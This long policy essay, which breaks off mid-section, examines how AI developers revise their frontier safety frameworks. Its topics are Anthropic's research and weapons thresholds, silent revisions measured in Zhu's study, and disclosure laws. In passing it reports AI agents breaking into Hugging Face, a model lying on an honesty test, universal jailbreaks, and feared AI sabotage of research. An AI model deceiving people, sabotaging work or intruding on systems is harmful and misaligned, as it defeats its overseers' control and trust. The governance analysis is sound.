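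Most of the gap between this 81 and the 1,000 in version 2.2 exists because the two calculations include different things, so it doesn't show that Anthropic made the threshold twelve times easier to reach. The 9 is only an example, and it leaves out improvements made after training. Leaving them out of the old estimate too gives 4.2 × 2.8, or about 12 times a year, and about 138 times for two years of progress in one year.

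Version 3.1 made two other changes to the threshold. One was to add a second test, which models pass if they could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Like the old AI R&D-4, this substitution test is based on the work a model can do, but it covers the whole research staff instead of one entry-level researcher. Because passing either test is enough, the addition can only make the threshold easier to reach than it would be with the acceleration test alone. It matters most if models can replace the staff but a shortage of computing power keeps progress from doubling.

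Version 3.1 also changed the baseline. Versions 2.2 and 3.0 compared progress with the average for 2018 to 2024, while version 3.1 compares it with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". The new baseline is better for isolating what AI contributes, since progress could double merely because a company bought more chips. But outsiders can estimate the 2018 to 2024 average, whereas the new baseline is hypothetical and only Anthropic has most of the information needed to estimate it.

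Anthropic said on its updates page that the April changes did not significantly alter the policy's substance. The policy's changelog also describes them as mostly clarifications but mentions "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. The changelog more accurately describes the changes to the baseline and the substitution test.

### July 2026: a second baseline

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It keeps the substitution test and the example of 81 times, both from version 3.1, but adds a second baseline to the acceleration test. Progress must now be double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without such help.

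We can write the three versions of the acceleration test as inequalities. Let *g* be the actual pace of progress, measured so that doubling it means two years' progress in one. Let *h* be the average pace from 2018 to 2024, *c* the pace expected today without significant help from AI, and *f* the fastest extended pace without such help. The tests require:

- version 3.0: *g* ≥ 2*h*
- version 3.1: *g* ≥ 2*c*
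- version 3.4: *g* ≥ 2 × the larger of *c* and *f*

The July test is never easier to meet than the April one, because the larger of *c* and *f* is at least *c*. Whether it is harder depends on the numbers. In the examples below, the average pace from 2018 to 2024 is 1 and the fastest extended pace is 1.2. The examples also assume that AI caused the whole difference between the actual pace and the pace expected without it, and that the other conditions are met.

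| Example | Actual pace | Pace without AI's help | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 1.1 | 0.5 | not met | met | not met |
| AI roughly doubles the pace | 2.1 | 1.0 | met | met | not met |
| AI raises the pace by more | 2.5 | 1.0 | met | met | met |

The first example is the case Anthropic describes in its changelog, in which progress is constant or slowing but much faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. The threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve AI systems at an increasing rate. Anthropic admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

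The argument is sound if the slowdown lasts. But if the slowdown comes from a temporary chip shortage, the pace without AI could return to 1 when the shortage ends, and the actual pace could jump to 2.2 with no improvement in the models. The April wording would have given a warning before the jump. Version 3.4 could still do so if someone foresaw the end of the shortage, because it lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

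The second example is harder to justify with the reason in the changelog. Progress has more than doubled compared with the historical average, so it is neither constant nor slowing. It falls short only because the July baseline is the *fastest* extended pace. One could defend that baseline because the pace of progress varies and an unusually good period might cross a threshold based on an average, but Anthropic gives a different argument.

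A smaller edit in the same direction changed the required trend from one that "could lead to" even greater acceleration, in version 3.1, to one that "seems likely to lead to" it, in version 3.4. The new wording fits Anthropic's explanation, and it requires more evidence to meet the threshold.

The research threshold now has fewer automatic consequences than AI R&D-5 did. Crossing it no longer commits Anthropic to ASL-4 security. The company has its own list of plans, including ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It places protection against the strongest state attackers in the column of recommendations for the industry. But two duties still depend on the threshold:

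- Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model above the threshold and leaves out information an outside researcher would consider important.
- It must delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. In the first case it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and in the second it must match its competitors' precautions.

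The July wording was already in force when METR examined Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but the wording still needs interpretation before that estimate can be judged against it. If METR's comparison period, which ended in October 2025, was the fastest extended period without significant help from AI, a doubling would be exactly enough to meet the threshold. If AI was already contributing significantly by mid-2025, that period can't serve as the baseline. Anthropic would also have to estimate how fast it would be progressing today without AI. METR's estimate had a wide range, so even someone who accepted its comparison period could not be sure that progress had doubled.

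### The insider exclusion of May 2025

A developer can also keep a threshold the same but change the safeguards required once a model reaches it. Anthropic did this on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with ASL-3 safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed a footnote about theft by the company's own staff.

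| | March 2025 (version 2.1) | May 2025 (version 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders covered | most insiders | "basic" insiders |
| Insiders excluded | highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised | all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state has compromised |

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with no special skill at theft counts as sophisticated if her job gives her that access. A "basic" insider is someone without it. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to steal the weights.

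Anthropic argued that the threats behind ASL-3 did not require protection from employees who could steal a model. The main threat was that many users would get a model without safeguards and that some would use it to make weapons. Anthropic thought a *universal jailbreak*, a method of getting around a model's safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that only a few employees could steal a model, so they did not add much to the overall risk. For automated research, it worried more about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company than about theft.

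The argument from small numbers is weaker than it looks, because if a single employee published the weights, everyone in the world could use the model without safeguards. Anthropic can still say that this is unlikely and that a jailbreak is easier, but then the argument depends on how trustworthy its staff are and how hard its model is to jailbreak.

The two texts don't show whether Opus 4 could have met the March standard. Anthropic might already have had controls that would stop most employees with access, in which case the revision made no difference to the release. It might also have needed more time to build them. Anthropic's updates page called the change a minor revision to a footnote. The change was short, but it may have affected the release.

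### The weapons thresholds

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for AI models that can substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test was whether a model could help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists roughly match a world-class state bioweapons team. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards for a model that reached this threshold.

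Version 3.0 replaced the earlier threshold with one for novel weapons and no longer mentioned radiological or nuclear ones. It also weakened the planned response to crossing the threshold. The company now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. Version 3.0 also dropped cyberattacks, which versions 2.0 to 2.2 had listed as a capability that needed continuing investigation, though not as a full threshold. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 covers them.

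On 26 May 2026, in version 3.3, Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold again.

| Part of the criterion | February to May 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help the AI gives | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for" scarce human expertise |
| Who receives it | threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
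| Harm the weapon could do | far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |
| Baseline | none stated | a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The revision made one part of the criterion easier to meet and another harder. A weapon as harmful as COVID-19 now counts, whereas previously it had to be far more harmful. But significant help from the model used to be enough, and now the team must be able to use it to do the whole job, from designing the agent to deploying it, when this would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's only explanation was that it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern".

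Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic published its system card, a report on capabilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross the novel-weapons threshold. The quoted phrase is very close to the wording Anthropic had just replaced, which raises the question of whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

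Mythos 5 might have met the old threshold. "Significantly uplift" and "significantly help" mean much the same thing, and the old text named moderately resourced teams only as an example. But the old threshold also required help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, and a model could significantly help a team with lesser weapons without helping with those. Whether Mythos 5 met it depends on which weapons Anthropic's testers had in mind when they wrote "significantly uplift". Anthropic could have settled this by scoring Mythos 5 under both wordings, as METR did with Opus 4.5 when it changed its tasks.

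### Dates of revisions and assessments

Several of these revisions took effect close to the assessment of an important model.

| Revision | What changed | Nearest assessment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Claude Opus 4 released on 22 May | 8 days before |
| 24 February 2026 | lower research threshold removed | Claude Opus 4.6 judged below it on 10 February | 14 days after |
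| 26 May 2026 | novel-weapons threshold reworded | Claude Mythos 5 judged below it on 9 June | 14 days before |
| 8 July 2026 | second baseline added to the research threshold | Risk Report covering the company's models as of 15 July | 7 days before |

The dates of revisions alone are weak evidence. If a company assesses an important model every six weeks, every day of the year is within three weeks of an assessment, so a revision made on a random date will usually look suspiciously close to one. Revisions and assessments can also coincide for an innocent reason, because people notice that a definition is ambiguous when they try to apply it to a new model.

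In February the verdict came before the revision, so the revision can't have affected it. In the other three cases, the new wording was in place before Anthropic published its conclusions. But training and testing a model takes months, so the company would have known a good deal about its models by the time the wording changed. The dates don't show what the people who revised the policy knew about the results, or whether that knowledge influenced them.

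### OpenAI: fewer levels and categories

OpenAI has revised its framework less often but restructured it more. It published a beta of the *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main categories | cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
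| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | risk no higher than Medium once safeguards are in place | safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, if capability is High |

Dropping the Low and Medium levels made little practical difference, because neither level prevented OpenAI from releasing a model. The condition for release is also similar in the beta and version 2, since both let OpenAI release a very capable model if it judges the safeguards good enough. The beta applied its levels to the risk that remained after safeguards, while version 2 applies them to the model's capability and has OpenAI judge the safeguards separately.

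Under the beta, OpenAI could not release a model whose persuasive abilities still posed a High risk after safeguards. Version 2 dropped the persuasion threshold, so the same finding would no longer block a release under the framework. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as its rules on how people may use its products.

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A footnote in Anthropic's version 2.1, published two weeks earlier, similarly said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge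 the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Under these clauses, a competitor's actions can reduce a developer's obligations without any further change to the policy's text.

Under OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, a model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. The baseline is fixed at 2024, so it can't shift over time. The required speed-up is much larger than Anthropic's. An AI system that tripled the 2024 rate of progress would not meet OpenAI's acceleration test for Critical, but could easily meet Anthropic's.

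OpenAI announced its August 2026 rewrite after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in gave OpenAI an obvious reason to reconsider its rules, but OpenAI was also revising its thresholds while deciding whether Astra had reached Critical cyber capability. Readers will need to know which version OpenAI applied to Astra to judge whether the rewrite affects any verdict.

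### Google DeepMind: a number and a date removed

Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research once gave "2x" as an example of substantial acceleration and used the rates of progress in 2020–2024 as the baseline. The company has since removed the example and replaced the dated baseline with "historical rates".

Without the date, the baseline can move. Removing the number could make the threshold easier or harder to reach than before, because "substantially" could mean a speed-up of 50% or a tripling. Suppose AI progress is now 1.8 times as fast as in 2020–2024. Google DeepMind could have said under the old wording that this was close to its example but below it, whereas under the new wording it could reasonably say either that the threshold had been reached or that it had not.

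In April 2026, Anthropic also dropped a dated baseline, but it kept the requirement that progress double. Its critics can therefore still argue about whether an estimate amounts to a doubling. With Google DeepMind's threshold, they would first have to agree on how much acceleration is substantial and which years count as history.

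## Visible revision: what readers can learn about a change

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the number and the date from its threshold for AI research and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Someone who read only the announcement would not have learned that this threshold had become vaguer. The example comes from Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how much developers tell readers when they revise their safety frameworks.

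A revision is *visible* to the extent that readers can learn what changed from the developer's own account. Readers could also compare the old and new texts, but that takes a long time, and the developer may have removed the old one. Zhu distinguishes four forms of account, listed here from least to most revealing.

| Form of account | What the developer publishes | What a reader can learn | Revisions in Zhu's collection |
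|---|---|---|---|
| None | only the new text | nothing, without comparing the texts | 4, all by xAI |
| Narrative | prose, usually an announcement post | the main themes and reasons | 4 |
| Itemised changelog | a list of separate changes | the changes the developer chose to list | 6 |
| Redline | a copy that marks every change of wording | every change, but not which ones matter | 5, all by Anthropic |

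This ranking is only about what changed. A redline shows edits without the reasons for them, so readers may learn more about a developer's thinking from a blog post. Readers can also miss an important edit among trivial ones in a redline. Anthropic published a redline of the May 2025 revision that excluded many insiders from its security standard, but on its updates page it called the change minor.

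Readers can miss an important change when a company publishes no account of it. In August 2025 xAI set a limit on deployment that required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general statement that it judges whether each risk is acceptable. Zhu found no account of that revision, so readers would have to compare the two versions to see that xAI had removed the number.

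### How Zhu measures silence

Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, together with each developer's accounts of its revisions. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version, giving 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full. Eight of the twelve have a narrative or itemised account of the revision, and the other four are xAI's.

The study counts *commitments*, which are statements that commit a developer to a practice, whether they say it "must" do something or only "may". Zhu looked for each of the old version's commitments in the new version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Relocated commitments now appear only in another document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted new commitments as additions.

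A change is *material* if it alters at least one of six things:

- scope, or what the commitment covers
- the threshold or trigger, or when it applies
- the actor, such as an outside tester
- the strength of the obligation, as when "will" becomes "may"
- disclosure, or what the developer tells people
- the consequence, or what the developer must do about a result

Other rewording isn't material. Zhu counts dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" as narrowing the scope, but dropping an item that follows "for example" changes nothing, because the rule stands without it. Google DeepMind's deletion of "e.g. 2x" would therefore not be material on its own, but its deletion of the dated baseline is.

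Zhu then classifies each change by what someone would learn from reading only the developer's account. A change is *announced* if the reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partly announced* if the reader would know which group of commitments to look at, but not what had happened to this one. For example, Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve months. It described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence", so readers could not tell that the discussions had become less frequent. A change is *silent* if the account doesn't identify even the group.

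These categories give two silent revision rates, depending on how we treat partial announcements:

- strict rate = (partly announced + silent) / all material changes
- lenient rate = silent / all material changes

### OpenAI's twelve items and 42 changes

OpenAI listed twelve changes when it replaced the beta of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Zhu found 42 material changes. OpenAI had announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce the other ten. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 24/42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10/42, or 24%.

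The changelog listed, as item 11, the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. The next day, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

Readers were less likely to hear about changes missing from the changelog. In the beta, OpenAI had said it would keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models so that they could help test them. The new version leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion. Under a new footnote, models derived from one below the High threshold, for example by fine-tuning it or training a smaller model to imitate it, will ordinarily need no additional safeguards. None of the changelog's twelve items mentions either change.

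The lenient rate describes what a journalist would miss if she were willing to look up the relevant part of the framework, since she can start from a partial announcement. The strict rate is more useful for someone who has only the changelog and wants to know whether OpenAI loosened a rule.

### The results for all developers

Across the eight pairs with an account, Zhu found 392 material changes. Developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The share of unannounced changes is 64% if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 30% if they don't (the lenient rate).

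| Revision | Words in the account | Items listed | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
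| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

A long account can still leave out a lot. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 without mentioning that it had dropped its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote 358 words about version 3.1 and had the lowest rates in the table.

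Zhu argues that the number of items matters more than the length. The strict rate has a rank correlation of -0.58 with the number of items and only -0.24 with the number of words. But with eight pairs, a correlation has to be stronger than about -0.7 to be statistically significant, so neither of these is. The correlation with the number of items also shrinks to -0.13 if we divide the number of items by the number of changes. The difference between itemised changelogs (61% on the strict reading) and narrative accounts (70%) could also be due to chance.

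The case for redlines is stronger, though a redline leaves no change undisclosed almost by definition, because it marks every edit. Zhu checked this on Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, and the redline marked all five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries alone left two of the five undisclosed on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading.

Zhu also looked at the direction of the changes, this time including xAI's. Developers weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of the 306 cases where they changed an existing one, or 75%. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Including them lowers the share to about 48% of material changes. The count also gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a promise to stop training.

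Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers failed to mention the two kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to describe a weakening in neutral terms, as Microsoft did with "adjusting".

Accounts may be incomplete because people who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process, which she called structural secrecy, in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. Such oversights wouldn't explain why the accounts are vaguer about changes that weaken the rules. Organisations may also describe themselves flatteringly to outsiders, which would explain the difference. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone intended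 to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about the new rules.

### How much the figures depend on the method

Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputed cases alone. Versions of Claude, an Anthropic model, did the rest of the coding, including the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The checks therefore mainly show that similar models apply the same rules in similar ways. It would be useful to repeat them with human coders, or at least with models from a company whose frameworks are not in the study.

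The coders agreed well about which changes were material. They agreed much less about whether a developer had announced a change or only partly announced it, and on a sample of fifty cases two further models fell below the usual minimum standard for reliability. This matters most for the lenient rate, which was 53% before Zhu re-examined the cases on which earlier runs had disagreed and recoded many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. On the fifty-case sample, the strict rate was 58% using Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% using those of the two further models.

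Three other choices affect the results:

- **Mixed changes.** If a developer made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Leaving out mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%. Even if we counted all of them as strengthenings, it would be about 58%.
- **The unit.** If we count sections instead of commitments, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. This is partly because a section counts as announced if the developer announced any one of the changes in it. If a section instead counts as silent when most of its changes are, the strict rate is 58%.
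- **The developers included.** Google DeepMind fully announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, the strict rates are about 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, so most of the gap disappears.

The last point and the small number of revisions both make it risky to generalise about the industry. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs, but a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided about 7% of the time. Zhu's significance test for the gap gives a smaller probability, about 2%, but it treats each change as independent even though one team may have written a whole changelog. Developers do seem to leave out or blur many of their changes, but it is less certain that they generally do so more when they weaken a commitment.

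### Reasons without a list

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the same twelve developers before Zhu's study, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and some of the revisions lowered their scores.

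| Developer | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | outside teams test its safeguards | outside teams may receive unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | notify law enforcement immediately | may notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | the case that a model is safe "will be updated" | it "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | three named councils oversee decisions | an "appropriate governance function" |

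Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening what it does internally, or the reverse. It may also have learned that the original commitment was a mistake. Unless the company publishes a changelog and its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell which of these happened. The table also leaves out commitments that companies strengthened. Zhu found that xAI strengthened ten in the same revision and Google DeepMind strengthened seven.

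Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as an example of a more transparent change because the company explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause. Yet on Zhu's strict measure, 67% of the changes in that revision were silent. Both assessments can be right. Anthropic explained its most important change in enough detail for readers to dispute its reasons, but it left them to find many of the smaller changes themselves.

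### Outside monitors

Readers can learn about policy changes from sources other than the developer, such as Watchtower, a log kept by the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project. It covers changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. The Midas Project noticed, for example, that Anthropic had deleted several commitments it made with the Biden administration in 2023, such as sharing information about managing AI risks. Anthropic appears to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The commitments were on a web page, not in the company's safety framework, so a study of framework versions would have missed the deletion.

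Monitors can also catch edits that developers make without changing the version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced this way. Most of the edits were trivial, such as correcting the spelling of a contributor's name. But in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the scope of its framework, which had covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones. Copies of version 1.1 from before and after the edit therefore have different scopes.

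A company's interpretation of its text is harder to monitor than its edits. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, which appeared to require safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously for long periods. Comparing versions of the text wouldn't reveal this disagreement, because OpenAI hadn't edited anything.

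Gallagher writes as a critic of self-regulation and chooses cases that support her argument, so her article doesn't show how often companies behave this way. This matters less for individual edits, as long as a monitor publishes both the old and new texts and readers can check them.

### What the law requires developers to tell readers

Some revisions now trigger legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its framework rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

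The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to attach a changelog to every update of their frameworks, "describing how and why" each was changed, with a version number and a date. They must also give the EU's AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks, and only when this is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

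| | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the update | the public | the AI Office |
| What the developer must provide | the new framework and a justification | the new framework and a changelog of how and why it changed |
| Deadline | 30 days | five business days after confirming the update |
| Redactions | allowed for reasons such as trade secrets and security, with an explanation | none in the AI Office's copy |
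| Duty to list every material change | no | not explicitly |

Gallagher notes that New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A company's legal obligations there therefore depend on the text of its framework, and readers need to know which version is in force to know what those obligations are.

California's rule doesn't define a material modification or require companies to keep the old version online. It also lets a company justify a change without saying what the change was. Anthropic came close to doing this in the 2 March 2026 changelog entry for its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". This tells readers roughly why the tiers changed, but not whether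 they became stricter. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't compare the texts to find out.

Gallagher objects that the compliance document is much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding mitigations. If California's duty to justify changes applies only to the compliance document, Anthropic could revise the Responsible Scaling Policy without being legally required to explain the changes. So far, it has still published an account of each revision to that policy.

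The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed after. Eight pairs are too few to show the law's effect, but there is little reason to expect that a duty to justify changes would produce a complete list of them.

### Whether developers should have to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The main argument for this is that a list is easy to verify. If a company says it changed a threshold because its understanding of the risk improved, outsiders can rarely prove otherwise. But if it says it made nine changes and someone finds a tenth, the list is clearly incomplete. A list would also help auditors, who may check a company against its current text without realising that last year's text was stricter.

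Listing every material change seems to require little work. Anthropic could have described all 86 material changes in version 3.0 in 4,300 words, at fifty words each, which is less than a third of the length of the account it published. The people who redraft a policy also know what they are changing, so they can list the changes with less work than an outsider would need to reconstruct them.

There are several objections:

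- **Companies would decide what is material.** They could leave out an awkward change by calling it editorial. Publishing a redline with the list would make this easier to catch.
- **Readers could drown in detail.** A redline of a complete rewrite is almost entirely red, and a change that matters could be item 61 of 86. Companies could put changes to thresholds and consequences first, but a long list would still need a summary.
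- **The direction of a change can be unclear.** Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold became easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. The list could give the old and new wording for such cases and say what moved each way, without an overall verdict.
- **Some details are sensitive.** A company may not want to reveal that it has relaxed a particular security control. California's law already lets companies redact such details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.
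- **Companies might promise less.** A developer with fifty precise commitments has many changes to report, whereas one that promises only to act responsibly may never have any.

The last objection seems the most serious, because several developers have already moved towards vaguer wording. A duty to list changes would work best alongside minimum requirements for what a framework contains. Otherwise a company could replace its numbers with general language in one embarrassing revision and have little to disclose afterwards.

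Listing changes publicly doesn't prevent a company from loosening its rules. Meta used to rule out releasing a model that reached its high-risk threshold, but now allows release if mitigations bring the risk down. Its changelog lists this as a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so readers can see that the rule is looser and object.

### AGI definitions

Most definitions of AGI have no changelog, and many have no version number. Zhu's method needs two versions of the same text and an account of the change, so it would not work on OpenAI's two published definitions. It isn't clear that OpenAI meant the second to revise the first.

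People who build tests tend to keep better records. For example, ARC Prize numbers the versions of its test, and METR reports scores for the same models on old and new tasks.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that their contract's definition of AGI had not changed. Outsiders had no text to check this against, since they knew the definition mainly from press reports of private documents.

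## Principled revision and goalpost moving: how to tell them apart

Readers could learn from a complete changelog that a threshold had moved, but not whether the developer had a good reason to move it. A revision is *principled* if the old criterion had a defect that would justify the change regardless of the next result. Epoch AI, for example, had good reason to correct the faulty problems in FrontierMath whether the corrections raised or lowered a particular model's score. Goalpost moving is changing a criterion because of the result itself.

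A revision can be principled even when it is convenient. For example, a company may be glad to find a real flaw in a threshold that its next model would have crossed.

### Explication and monster-barring

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used *explication* to mean replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that suits a particular purpose. One of his examples was "fish", a word people once also applied to whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, because the animals in the narrower group have much more in common. Carnap thought a good replacement should be similar enough to the old concept to take its place in most uses, exact, useful for stating general truths, and as simple as possible.

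Aguilera Briones applies this idea to AGI. He asks what a concept of AGI would have to do to serve its purpose, and which proposed definitions do that, rather than what the term really means. The answer can vary with the purpose. A test based on $100 billion of profits made some sense in a contract meant to repay investors, but it would be a bad replacement for the scientific concept because it has little to do with intelligence. People who want to replace a definition should therefore state its purpose before they see the result, because otherwise they can pick a purpose that justifies almost any definition.

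Imre Lakatos described a bad way of changing definitions in *Proofs and Refutations*, which is set in an imaginary mathematics class. The students are discussing Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2

Here V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One student then brings up a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F is 4. Another student insists that such a monster isn't a polyhedron and offers a new definition that excludes it. Lakatos called this *monster-barring*, which saves the formula without explaining why it failed.

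A better response is to find the step in the proof that doesn't work for the hollow cube. The proof starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible with the hollow cube, because its surface is in two separate pieces. The students can then restrict the formula to solids that allow this step, and anyone can check whether a new solid does.

Someone who excludes an awkward AI system from a definition should similarly be able to say which property of the system matters and what else that property would exclude. Hofstadter did this when he gave up on chess as a proxy for intelligence and explained how a machine could win without thinking deeply. xAI's claim that its honesty limit did not apply to coding models looks more like monster-barring, unless xAI can explain why lying matters less in a coding model.

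Outsiders can rarely see the reasons for a revision directly, so they need indirect evidence. Below, I apply four useful questions to one AGI case, the replacement of ARC-AGI-1 by ARC-AGI-2, and one threshold case, Anthropic's rewording of its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026.

### Would the change have happened anyway?

A real defect in a criterion would justify revising it even if the latest result had gone the other way. ARC-AGI-2 does well by this standard. Simple brute-force search could solve many tasks in the first version, and those tasks would have been just as flawed if OpenAI's o3 had scored 30% on that version instead of 76% or more.

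The weapons threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute for" scarce expertise, explaining that the new wording better tracks the threat. That explanation doesn't show whether Anthropic would have made the change if its testers had found Mythos 5 useless to a weapons team. In Anthropic's favour, the same revision extended the threshold to weapons merely as harmful as COVID-19, which a company that only wanted to keep its model below the threshold would have had no reason to do.

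Nobody can observe what an organisation would have done after a different result, but its other revisions offer some evidence. METR's new tasks raised Opus 4.5's time horizon in January 2026, and its correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models. An organisation that has made both upward and downward revisions is more believable when it says it would have made a particular revision whatever the result.

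### Was the defect on record?

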